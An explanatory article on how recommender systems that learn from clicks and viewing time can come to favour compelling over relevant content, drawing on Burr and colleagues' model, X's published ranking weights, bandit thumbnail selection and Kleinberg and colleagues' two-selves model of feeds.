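# Recommender systems that learn to show the most compelling content instead of the most relevant

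## Relevant and compelling content: the problem stated

A recommender system is software that selects, orders and presents items, such as videos, posts, news stories or products, for each user. Recommender systems fill social media feeds, the home pages of video and music services, and the product lists of online shops. They exist because the catalogues are too large to search by hand, and because people often cannot name what they would like to see, such as a report on a news event they have not heard of. Most of these systems also learn from what their users do, which can lead them to show the most compelling content instead of the most relevant.

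Suppose a commuter opens a news app for a two-minute summary of the morning's events. The app has one, but above it is a clip of a politician walking out of an interview, with a still of his angry face and a headline that doesn't say why he left. She watches that clip and two more like it, and reaches her stop without opening the summary. A system that counts clicks and viewing time would record this as a success, because she opened three clips and watched for eleven minutes. Its log doesn't show that she came for the summary, and the system now has slightly more evidence that she will watch clips of this kind.

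Reward is the number that designers set a learning system to increase. Recommender systems usually compute it from engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, likes, replies and return visits. According to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), platforms choose these behaviours as signs of value to the user, the platform or somebody else, but no such sign matches the value exactly. People decide which behaviours to count, and companies revise those decisions. *Agentic AI* (2026) dates YouTube's best-known revision to around 2011–2012, when the company moved from click-through rate (the share of displayed links that people click) to watch time and session length.

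The commuter's morning also depended on how the app laid out her options. Behavioural economists call this choice architecture. In *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, Jesse and Jannach (2020) follow the economist Richard Thaler in defining it as "the environment in which people make decisions". In a feed, it covers which items appear, their order and images, what plays by default and when notifications arrive. A system that shows ten items out of a million hides the rest, and whatever it puts first gains from the position. Jesse and Jannach note that no presentation is entirely neutral, since designers must choose some order. Every recommender system therefore influences people, so an objection to that influence has to concern where it leads.

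### The model of Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, who worked on artificial intelligence and philosophy at the University of Bristol, described situations like the commuter's in general terms in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (2018). They wrote about "intelligent software agents", programs that model their surroundings, use the model to act towards a goal, and update it from what happens next. Recommender systems are their running example. Such a program's surroundings include a person, and its reward depends on what that person does.

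The system chooses items, and perhaps also their layout, order and timing. The user responds by clicking, watching or leaving. Her response determines the system's reward, and the system also uses it as training data to revise its model of her before choosing again. A click shows that an item earned a reward but, as Burr and colleagues point out, not why it did.

They describe the system's choice with the standard formula of decision theory:

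EU(a, sᵢ) = Σⱼ P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) × U(a, sⱼ)

Here a is an action, such as putting the clip at the top, and sᵢ is the current situation. Each sⱼ is a situation that could follow, such as "she clicks" or "she leaves". P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) is the probability of that outcome, given the action and the current situation, and U(a, sⱼ) is what the outcome is worth to the system. The action's expected utility, EU, is the sum of each outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. The system takes the action with the highest expected utility, written a* = argmaxₐ EU(a, sᵢ). P represents the system's beliefs, which improve as it learns, and U represents its goal, which the designers fix.

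An example with invented numbers shows why the division matters. Suppose a click scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The commuter would open the clip with probability 0.5 if it came first, and the summary with probability 0.3 if that came first. The expected reward is 0.5 for leading with the clip and 0.3 for leading with the summary, so the clip goes first. Now suppose each opened item scores what she would say, on reflection, it was worth to her, which is 1 for the clip and 4 for the summary. The expected reward is then 0.5 for the clip and 1.2 for the summary, so the summary goes first. Both calculations use the same predictions of her behaviour and differ only in U, so the fault in the first ranking lay in U and better prediction would not have helped her.

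Real systems seldom work through every possible outcome, and many learn rules of thumb that estimate an action's reward directly. Burr and colleagues mention bandit algorithms, which try several options and increasingly use those that earn the most reward. A bandit algorithm that chooses among preview images could settle on angry faces even if it has no representation of anger and nobody at the company decided to exploit it. The 2018 paper allows that a learning process may find a highly effective shortcut by chance and then keep using it.

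### Four kinds of influence

A system whose reward depends on a person can increase that reward in several ways, which Burr and colleagues classify by how each affects the person's decision.

Coercion removes options or attaches conditions to them, as when a viewer has to sit through a promotional video before she can watch what she came for. Deception leaves her options unchanged but misrepresents what they lead to. The usual example is clickbait, where the reader acts sensibly on a false premise.

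The other two kinds, trading and nudging, involve neither force nor falsehood, and the paper groups them as persuasion. In trading, the system offers something it predicts will benefit both sides. A hotel booking site may ask a traveller whether she cares more about location or price, rank the hotels accordingly, and so earn a booking. Even then, the system models her interests but does not adopt them, since her gain is only a means to its reward. Nudging relies on biases and mental shortcuts, for instance by using an emotional association to get the user to click on an item that is second-best for them. The angry face in the news app is a nudge, provided that the clip contains what the image and headline suggest.

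Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the word "nudge" for influence that leaves people free to choose and helps them choose better. Burr and colleagues drop the second condition, so a nudge in their usage may or may not benefit the user. A fitness tracker also nudges its wearer when it reminds her of a bedtime she had committed to.

In a system that learns from clicks, trading, which offers readers stories they want, is hard to distinguish from nudging, which offers stories they cannot pass over. The system records both kinds of click in the same way. A system built only to trade could therefore drift into nudging, and its reward would not show the change.

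### Feedback, and users who change

Everything so far treats the user as fixed, but people also learn. Burr and colleagues use the term second-order effects for lasting changes in a user's beliefs or tastes that come from prolonged interaction with a system (also called preference shift). The formula also describes the user's own decisions, where a changed belief is a change in P and a changed taste is a change in U. A reader whose feed leans one way politically may mistake that leaning for general opinion, because people tend to treat the stories they see as a fair sample. A viewer who finds something enjoyable each time she opens a video site may come to seek out that kind of video more often. Either change can be a side effect of getting the next click, without the system aiming at it.

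Such changes can reinforce themselves. In a positive feedback loop, a change causes more of the same change, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. In a negative feedback loop, a change triggers a response that counteracts it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating once a room is warm. Burr and colleagues describe how a positive loop could arise in political news. A reader picks articles that match her views, and the system recommends more of them. Her views shift in response, and she begins to click on more extreme articles. The system then learns from those clicks.

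Burr and colleagues wrote that when a system controls parts of the choice architecture and learns which of them raise its reward, a positive feedback loop may emerge that promotes "not the most relevant offers for the user, but rather the most compelling". This could happen even if the commuter's tastes stayed the same, because the system would only need to get steadily better at finding what she taps. If her tastes did move towards the clips, the loop would run faster.

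The same sentence ends by calling the scenario "in need of investigation". The paper presents a conceptual framework and reviews existing techniques, but it offers no measurements showing that the loop occurs on any platform. Later experiments took up that question. An essay on the site Tech Policy Press, *From filter bubbles, echo chambers, and rabbit holes to feedback loops*, sensibly proposes splitting such loops into stages and asking a falsifiable question about each. This approach suits the 2018 conjecture well because the loop could fail at any stage. For example, a system might learn from clicks but have little control over presentation, or it might control presentation where people click mostly on what they want.

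### Where the two come apart

An item is relevant if it serves a need or interest that the user would endorse on reflection. It is compelling if it is likely to trigger the behaviour the system is rewarded for, whether or not she would endorse it. An item can be both, because relevance concerns the user's considered judgement and the other property concerns her behaviour. Which items are compelling also depends on the reward. When YouTube switched from clicks to watch time, a dull video with a misleading title became less compelling and a long video that people sat through became more so, though the audience was the same.

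Industry usage blurs the distinction between relevant and compelling content. Stray and colleagues write that a typical system gives each candidate item a "relevance score", which usually reflects predicted engagement. A company can therefore truthfully say that it ranks items by relevance when it is ranking them by how compelling they are.

Showing the most compelling item often does no harm, because it is also the most relevant one. When someone plays a recommended song by a favourite band and enjoys it, the play accurately signals relevance. Personalised ranking can also serve people well in the field. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings brought consumers substantial gains over a uniform ordering by bestsellers, although some consumers gained much more than others.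 But a purchase costs money and usually takes some thought, so the result may not carry over to feeds, where the next tap is free. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that high-volume behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, which would make a feed more likely than a shop to favour compelling items over relevant ones.

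*When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (Li and Tuzhilin, 2026) shows that designers can score how compelling an item is separately from how well it matches a user's tastes. It measures the curiosity that an item evokes in a particular person. The measure assumes that people feel curious when they notice a gap in their knowledge, which requires them to know something about the subject already. The score therefore rises and then falls as the gap widens, and it depends on how much similar material the person has watched. In a survey, the measure matched the curiosity that people reported. In a test on a major Asian video platform, adding it to an ordinary prediction of relevance raised click-through rate, video views and time spent above those of the existing system. The company has since deployed the combined system.

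Li and Tuzhilin present this as a benefit to viewers because it offers a way out of repetitive recommendations. They may well be right, since curiosity is often an interest that people endorse. But they also list, among established uses of curiosity, headlines that hold back the key fact of a story, the device that caught the commuter. Clicks, views and time spent all measure engagement, so they can rise whether a viewer was glad to have her curiosity raised or later wished she had scrolled past.

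The problem arises only when the most compelling items are not the most relevant ones. Items the user would not endorse then rank above the items she came for, such as the summary. An outsider cannot identify these cases by judging a clip trivial, because some people open a news app to see the walkout, and for them the clip is relevant.

### Searches that end and feeds that continue

The same problem is milder in search engines, because users say what they want. Ben Gomes, then an engineer at Google, wrote in the company blog post *Search quality, continued* (2008) that Google measured its success in search partly by how quickly people left, whereas most other sites measured how long they stayed. Google's list of company principles, *Ten things we know to be true*, likewise gives the goal as having people leave its website as quickly as possible. These are a company's descriptions of itself,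 but the logic is sound. A good answer creates negative feedback, because it removes the need that prompted the query and so ends the visit.

A search engine's metrics can improve when its results get worse, as happened at Microsoft's Bing. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that a bug in one experiment gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again, and revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the advertisements looked better beside the bad results. Query share and revenue were among the company's top long-term goals, so a system trained to raise those two numbers in the short term would have been rewarded for making the search results worse.

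The Bing team responded by breaking monthly queries down into the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session. The team wanted more sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied people come back, and fewer queries per session, as long as people completed their task. This condition can be applied because people state their task in the query.

Most feeds have no query, so there is no moment when the user's need is visibly met, and a longer stay looks like better service. Longer stays also make money for the platform. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), people in experiments whose feeds are ranked by predicted engagement consistently spend substantially more time on a platform, and return to it at higher rates, than people with chronological feeds. These results could mean that the feed has become more useful or that it has become harder to put down. If the commuter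 had typed "news summary" into a search engine and received the three clips, her next query would have shown that they weren't what she needed. The news app's only evidence was her eleven minutes of viewing.

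## How a feed scores, orders and presents content

Every time the commuter opens a feed, software has to almost instantly select the few items that fit on her screen from a huge stock. Most large feeds do this in the same stages. These stages are easiest to see at X, formerly Twitter, because it has published much of its code, first in 2023, again in 2025 and several times in 2026.

### From millions of posts to thirty-five

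When a user opens X's For You feed, the first stage, candidate retrieval, cuts millions of posts down to few enough for a slower, more thorough model to evaluate one by one. In the design that X (2026) describes, a store of recent posts named Thunder supplies posts from accounts the user follows, and a model named Phoenix searches everyone else's. Phoenix converts the user's history into a list of numbers and each post into another list of the same length. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports about 1,700 candidates per request for the 2025 code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the August 2026 code, reports a few thousand.

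Filters then remove duplicates, posts she has already seen, and posts by accounts she has blocked. For each remaining post, a second model estimates how likely she is to like it, reply to it, repost it, open it, report it, block its author and so on. X's 2025 code had 15 such predictions, and the August 2026 code has about sixty. The model's inputs are her history and the post itself, so the other candidates don't affect its estimates for that post.

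A separate step combines the predictions into one number:

score = Σₖ wₖ × pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that this user will take action k on this post, and wₖ is the weight the company gives that action. Harmful or unwelcome actions, such as reporting the post, have negative weights. The system sorts the posts by score, keeps the top 50, runs a last round of safety checks and delivers 35. Engineers call a set of items delivered together a slate.

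The sum is a working version of the expected-utility formula that Burr and colleagues used, with the company's weights in place of U. Nearly every term concerns her reaction to this one post rather than a longer-term outcome, such as whether she will still be using X next year, though some platforms do train for that.

### What a reply is worth

When Twitter released its code in 2023, it also published the weights, which were not in the code because the company changed them often and stored them separately. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called this the first time a major social media platform had disclosed its engagement formula.

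Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an independent reading of the code, gives the same weights for likes and replies. Hello AI's *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm* also lists 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with, and about −369 for a report. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes a widely shared summary that valued a reply at 27 retweets. That must be a mistake, since 13.5 is 27 times the weight of a like.

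A simplified feed might score two posts using only the chances that a user will like or reply to them. The first post, a pleasant photograph, has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply. The second, a provocative opinion, has a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply.

- Photograph: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.002 = 0.050 + 0.027 = 0.077
- Opinion: 0.5 × 0.03 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.015 + 0.270 = 0.285

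The opinion scores almost four times as high, although the user is more than three times as likely to press "like" on the photograph. She is also more likely to do nothing with the opinion. With these probabilities, the opinion ranks higher whenever a reply is worth more than about 1.94, so the order depends on a value that somebody at the company chose. People also reply to argue, and 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes fights in the replies as a driver of engagement on X.

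The 2023 weights are out of date, and for a while outsiders had nothing to replace them with. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in the 2025 code, but all had a default value of zero because X kept the real values elsewhere. They concluded that the code showed which behaviours the system predicted but not which it rewarded. X moved to a new repository on 20 January 2026. Elon Musk was promising updates every four weeks at the time, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The working weights came out on 13 August, and Antipov (2026) reports them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

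| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

Copying a post's link now has the largest ordinary positive weight, at 20. With the new weights the photograph scores 0.060 and the opinion 0.115, so the opinion still comes first, but by a smaller margin. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reply to an original post counts 20 instead of 5 when the user and the author follow each other. If the opinion is such a post, it scores 0.415 and the margin grows again.

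The weights multiply the predicted probability that this particular viewer will act on a post, not the number of people who have already done so. Soon after the August release, people divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The company added a correction to the code the next day. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so if the chance of a like is 3%, a typical chance of a report is below 0.003%. The like term then adds 0.015 to the score, and the report term subtracts less than about 0.007. Rare actions need large weights to have much effect on the score, so a large weight is weak evidence that the company considers that action important. The photograph and the opinion have the same weights, so their order still depends on how much their predictions differ.

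The formula now includes viewing time too. In 2023 Narayanan was glad to find no prediction of whether a user would pause over a tweet, because rewarding pauses spreads material that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share. The August 2026 configuration gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004. If the prediction enters the sum in plain seconds, ten extra seconds would add 0.04, the same as raising the predicted chance of a like by eight percentage points. On 20 October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had announced two further changes, a model that predicts viewing time more accurately and another that retrieves posts people are likely to read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out that X has not disclosed how much these models count against the older signals.

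### Adjustments after the sum

X adjusts the order given by the weighted sums before users see it. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third about 44%, and later ones at least 25%. One post by a little-known author can move up to around fifteenth place so that the system can learn how people respond to it. Another step spreads similar posts apart, and the ad-placement software may then reorder posts to keep brands from appearing beside unsuitable posts.

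Some past score adjustments had little to do with the viewer's interest. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies those multipliers, but the ranking model still uses the author's paid badge as an input, with an unknown effect. Other platforms adjust scores for particular campaigns. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video service that raised the scores of celebrities' bedtime reminders between 1 and 5 a.m. so that the reminders would enter the feed.

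X's statement that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" is fair as a description of the model's inputs. Engineers used to design these one by one, and the model now learns from raw sequences of behaviour instead. But people still set the weights and multipliers that turn its predictions into a feed, and they could change them quickly.

Even the August release leaves gaps. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X withheld the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, saying that spammers would exploit them. Bekavac and Mayer raise the general problem that outsiders cannot confirm that a platform runs the code it publishes. A more serious limit for the question of compelling content, which Narayanan identified in 2023, is that source code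 does not show how users and the system change each other. Finding that out takes experiments.

### Recommenders built like language models

Since January 2026, X has used a ranking model that it adapted from Grok. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and it processes a user's past actions as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. It still outputs probabilities, which the formula adds up.

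Other systems change the process itself. *OneRec* (Deng et al., 2025) describes a model at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, that combines retrieval and ranking into one step. The model gives each video a short code made of several symbols, then generates the codes for a whole batch of videos one symbol at a time, as a chatbot generates a sentence. To steer the model towards what viewers respond to, the engineers trained a second model to score its lists and used those scores to correct it. When Kuaishou tried the system on its main feed, watch time rose by 1.6%.

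In a design like this, nobody could score the photograph and the opinion by hand from a table of weights, because the trade-off between behaviours lies partly in the scoring model and partly in what the generator has learned from it. A platform could still publish how it computed the training reward, which would be the closest equivalent to the weights that Twitter released.

Language models also let users put requests into words. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (October 2026) announced that Facebook users can type what they want to see more or less of, and that the feed adjusts during the same session. The commuter could ask for morning news summaries and no walkouts, which would give the feed something like a search query. But Meta combines the request with what it already infers from likes, comments and viewing, and the announcement doesn't specify how much weight each gets. The feed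 could still rank the clip above the summaries if it strongly predicts that she will watch it.

### Everything around the item

Platforms can also vary how they present content, which Stray and colleagues count among the design decisions that shape social media's effects. The same clip can appear with a different still image or headline. Autoplay makes watching the default by starting the next video unless the viewer stops it. A notification can prompt a visit that would not otherwise have happened, and a system can learn what time of day each person is most likely to respond to one. X's older code repository, *The Algorithm*, has separate components for recommended notifications.

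Position alone changes what people look at. *The Power of Rankings* (2018), by the economist Raluca Ursu, used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some visitors hotels in random order. Hotels placed higher got more clicks, but once people had clicked on a hotel, its position didn't affect whether they booked it. A system that learns from clicks has to correct for this, or it will treat clicks caused by its own ranking as evidence of what users prefer.

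### How a bandit picks a thumbnail

A bandit algorithm can make such choices. Suppose the news app has three thumbnails for the clip of the politician: a wide shot of the studio, the politician smiling, and his or her angry face. A click again earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The true click rates are 4%, 5% and 8%, but the algorithm starts without them.

It begins by showing each image 1,000 times and recording the result.

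| Thumbnail | Times shown | Clicks | Estimated click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studio | 1,000 | 41 | 4.1% |
| Smiling | 1,000 | 52 | 5.2% |
| Angry | 1,000 | 79 | 7.9% |

From then on, it shows the image with the highest estimate nine times out of ten, and one time in ten it picks any of the three at random, in case an early estimate was wrong. After each view, it updates the estimate for the image it showed. For example, if the next person clicks on the angry face, the estimate becomes 80 clicks in 1,001 views, or 7.99%.

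Over the next 10,000 views, the angry face appears about 9,333 times and each of the others about 333 times. The app can expect roughly 777 clicks, compared with 567 if it kept showing the images equally often.

The system stored only two counts for each image. Those counts would be the same, and so would its choice, whether people wanted to see the argument that the angry face suggested or closed the clip within seconds.

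As with the clip and the summary, changing the reward can change which image the algorithm picks. The app might count only clicks that led to a completed viewing. If 25% of those who clicked on the angry face finished the clip, compared with 60% for the other two images, the rates would be 2.0% for the angry face, 2.4% for the studio and 3.0% for the smile, so the same algorithm would settle on the smile.

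Real versions are more refined. Some choose at random in proportion to how likely each option is to be the best, which wastes fewer views on poor options. X's August code includes a method of this family for posts that few people have seen, with likes as the reward, though it is off by default. Contextual bandits keep separate estimates for different kinds of user, so the commuter might get the angry face while her neighbour gets the studio.

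### Headlines, artwork and matched advertisements

Editors at the news site Upworthy did much the same by hand between 2013 and 2015. They wrote several headlines for a story, showed them to randomly chosen visitors, and used the results to pick a winner. Matias, Munger and colleagues published the records of 32,487 such tests as *The Upworthy Research Archive* (2021). In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson and colleagues analysed the wording of headlines from about 105,000 versions of stories, which had drawn 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million views. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it.

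Readers were shown headlines at random, so this is good evidence that wording affects clicks. The effect is small, since a 2.3% increase raises the overall click rate from about 1.54% to about 1.58%. The data also come from one site with a particular style, a decade ago. But small advantages can accumulate when a system tests complete headlines and keeps the best performer for every story. An editor who looked only at the winners would gradually learn to write more negative headlines.

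The image shown with a film can affect how many people play it. In a company blog post, *Selecting the best artwork for videos through A/B testing* (2016), Gopal Krishnan of Netflix described a test in which the company showed randomly assigned groups of members different images for *The Short Game*, a documentary about child golfers. Compared with the original image, one alternative raised the share of people who played the film by 14%, and another raised it by 6%. Netflix also tracked how long people watched, to identify images that led people to start the film and then abandon it.

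Netflix later used contextual bandits to choose which image of a film to show each member. Chandrashekar and colleagues illustrated the method in *Artwork Personalization at Netflix* (2017) with the film *Good Will Hunting*. Someone who watches many romances might see its two lovers, and someone who prefers comedies might see Robin Williams. Either image could help a person notice a film they would enjoy, but personalized images can also mislead. In 2018 *The Guardian* reported complaints from Black subscribers whose posters featured Black actors with only minor parts in the film. Netflix replied that it did not ask members about their race and used only their viewing history. Both accounts can be true, because a bandit that learns which images people with similar viewing histories respond to can produce this pattern without any record of race.

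*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known study of matching messages to personality. The researchers ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers target personality directly, so the researchers targeted people who had liked pages that earlier data linked to a trait. In one campaign, for a beauty retailer, they wrote one set of advertisements for extraverts and another for introverts, and showed both sets to both groups. People who saw the set that matched their personality were about 1.5 times as likely to buy as those who saw the other set. Across the campaigns, matching produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases.

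Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (2018) that the people who saw the two versions may have differed before they saw them. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software selects who in that audience sees each advertisement, favouring people it predicts will respond. If it showed the matching version to people who were already more likely to buy, that version would do better even if matching had no effect. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain results that held across different products and traits.

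The objection is right about the design, since the campaigns lacked the random assignment that makes the Upworthy tests convincing, but it does not show that the effect was zero. Purchases were also rare, with the beauty campaign reaching about 3.1 million people and selling to 390 of them, roughly one in 8,000. Raising that rate by half can be worth money to a retailer, but it is far from controlling what an individual does. The study therefore supports the modest claim that matching may help, though by how much is uncertain. The disputed mechanism is also an example of a learning system steering each message to the people most likely to respond.

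### When AI writes the offer

In all these tests, people made the options and software chose among them. The bandit could only find the best of the three thumbnails it was given. A generative model can make new ones, and a company can train it on the same clicks.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model to write advertisements that draw more clicks. An advertiser writes a text, and the model suggests variations. Meta's engineers used records of past advertisements to train a scoring model that predicts which of two texts will draw more clicks. They then adjusted the language model so that its suggestions scored higher. In a ten-week randomised test with nearly 35,000 advertisers and 640,000 variations, texts from the adjusted model had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than texts from a model that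 had only imitated good advertisements. This difference isolates the effect of training on clicks. The test measured success by clicks, so it doesn't show what readers gained.

A model can also write a separate version for each kind of person, at almost no cost. It is less clear whether this persuades people better than one good message for everybody. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages to suit different psychological profiles. Across studies with 1,788 participants, the matched messages were more influential than unmatched ones, judged mostly by the participants' own ratings. But in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 details about 8,587 people and measured its effect on their political views.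 Its messages persuaded people, but those written for the individual did no better on average than the general ones. The second study is larger and measured changes in opinion, so it is the better guide for politics. Getting someone to tap on a post in a feed is easier than changing their mind.

The item itself can now vary as well. In September 2025 Meta opened Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos. As long as people choose what to generate, the recommender still selects from a catalogue, though a much larger one. A platform could go further and generate a clip to suit one viewer's predicted response, in which case the angry face in the thumbnail need not come from a real event. Platforms also use AI to sort AI-generated content. The 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer examined can attach a "slop score" from Grok to each post. "Slop" is a common insult for low-quality AI-generated content,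 but the released code does not define it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the score measures how a post was made or how bad it is.

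## Why clicks and viewing time misreport what people want

Systems that learn from clicks and viewing time assume that people choose what they prefer, so their preferences can be inferred from their choices. Economists call this assumption revealed preference, and Burr and colleagues trace it to Paul Samuelson, who wrote about it in 1938. It suits recommender systems because behaviour is plentiful and easy to record, whereas few people answer surveys. The assumption is also often correct. For example, someone who buys a ticket to York almost certainly wants to go there.

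Clicks and viewing time are poor evidence of what people want when people do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. She may love chips and want more, or she may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. Her eating looks the same in both cases, so a host who refills the bowl to be kind can easily make things worse. Refilling a bowl of salad would carry little of this risk, because people rarely eat salad on impulse against their better judgment.

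### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues turn the example into a model of a feed. The user sees one item after another, and two "selves" take turns deciding whether she continues. Her reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is interested. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. For every item she views, it also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing.

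A user's impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of her. With probability p, the item appeals to that self, and she moves on to the next item before her reflective self considers leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

A session therefore has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, she gains v − W per item. The second begins when her reflective self has had enough and ends when an item fails to hold her impulsive self. It lasts p/(1−p) items on average, and each costs her W and gives her nothing. Adding the phases together gives:

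expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected net value = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it stays away if the expected net value is negative.

Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9. The user then wants ten items on average, and each is worth 0.5 more to her than the alternative. The table shows the effect of making the platform's content more moreish without changing anything else.

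| Moreishness p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 2/3 | 12 | 3 |
| 4/5 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Every item beyond the tenth reduces her net value by 1, so five extra items cancel the whole gain. The paper's expression for the tipping point, 1 − W/((v−W)/(1−q) + W), also gives 1 − 1/6, or 5/6. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in general that if only p varies, the value of p that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net value of zero.

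A platform that tracked session length would see it rise steadily and then suddenly collapse. The model offers an explanation for why some people use an app heavily and then delete it. The drop is abrupt because everyone in the example is identical and correctly predicts how their own sessions will go. In a real population, people with better things to do would leave earlier, and some people would misjudge their sessions and keep coming back even though the app left them worse off.

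### How a well-meaning platform gets it wrong

In the paper's model, the platform aims only to maximise the user's net value, but it can observe only how long she stays.

Suppose the platform tests two changes, each of which lengthens the average session from 10 items to 15. The first raises p from 0 to 5/6, perhaps by adding autoplay and cliffhangers, and reduces the user's net value from 5 to 0. The second leaves p at 0 and raises q from 0.9 to 14/15, perhaps by finding more subjects she cares about, and increases her net value from 5 to 7.5. Session length rises equally in both tests, so the platform would approve both changes. Abolishing advertising would not solve this problem. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a browser plug-in written to help users would have to favour engaging items if it could learn only from the same records.

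Longer sessions can also be good for users, as the change in q shows. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare. Moreishness can also come with enjoyment. Suppose v rises with p in the worked example, so that v = 1.5 + p. Net value then climbs from 5 to a peak of about 9.7, at p ≈ 0.68 and a session of roughly 12 items, before falling to zero at about 24 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide only until sessions reach about 12 items, and session length alone does not show where the peak is.

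Engagement can mislead even when people aren't acting on impulse. Someone who needed one short instructional video may end up watching a series of long ones, much as Bing's bug made people search again. In the model, the long series has a higher q but a lower v than the short video.

To distinguish these cases, a platform needs information from outside the session, such as whether fewer people visit or what users later think of the time they spent. It could also insert a break, which gives users who were continuing on impulse a chance to leave, while those whose reflective self is still interested will carry on. The size of p on any real platform has to be estimated from data.

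### BBC readers and the tabloids

Cristianini, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, had already helped build a system that learned from news readers' clicks. *What Makes Us Click* (Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini, 2012) used a year of articles from six news outlets, including the BBC, that each published a list of top stories and a list of most-clicked ones. The researchers paired each top story that had become popular with one from the same outlet and day that had not, and trained a model to identify the popular one. The model used only the headline and short description, which is roughly what readers see before they click. Its accuracy was modest, staying above 60% for most outlets on articles published months later, where guessing would give 50%.

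The researchers then used the model of BBC readers to score the top stories of 33 British and American outlets. Three tabloids, the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun*, scored highest, and the BBC came 25th. An outlet's average score across all six audiences rose with the share of its adjectives that carried sentiment (a correlation of 0.68). This fits the later finding that negative words drew clicks at Upworthy.

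Burr and colleagues asked why BBC readers don't read the tabloids if they find tabloid stories so appealing. They suggested that these readers may not seek out such stories but find them hard to pass over. A system trained on their clicks would then learn "what they cannot resist".

This is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The model extrapolated from the words in BBC headlines. No one offered BBC readers a tabloid story or asked them whether they were glad to have clicked on the BBC's articles. The ranking also partly reflects editors' choices. The *Mirror*'s top stories scored about as high as the BBC's own most popular articles, so its front page resembled the part of the BBC's output that readers clicked on most. The BBC model also scored the BBC's politics articles higher than its entertainment articles, so it did not simply favour gossip. BBC readers were unusual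 in this. In a follow-up, *The Appeal of Politics on Online Readers*, the same researchers found that public affairs content made an article less appealing to 12 of 14 audiences.

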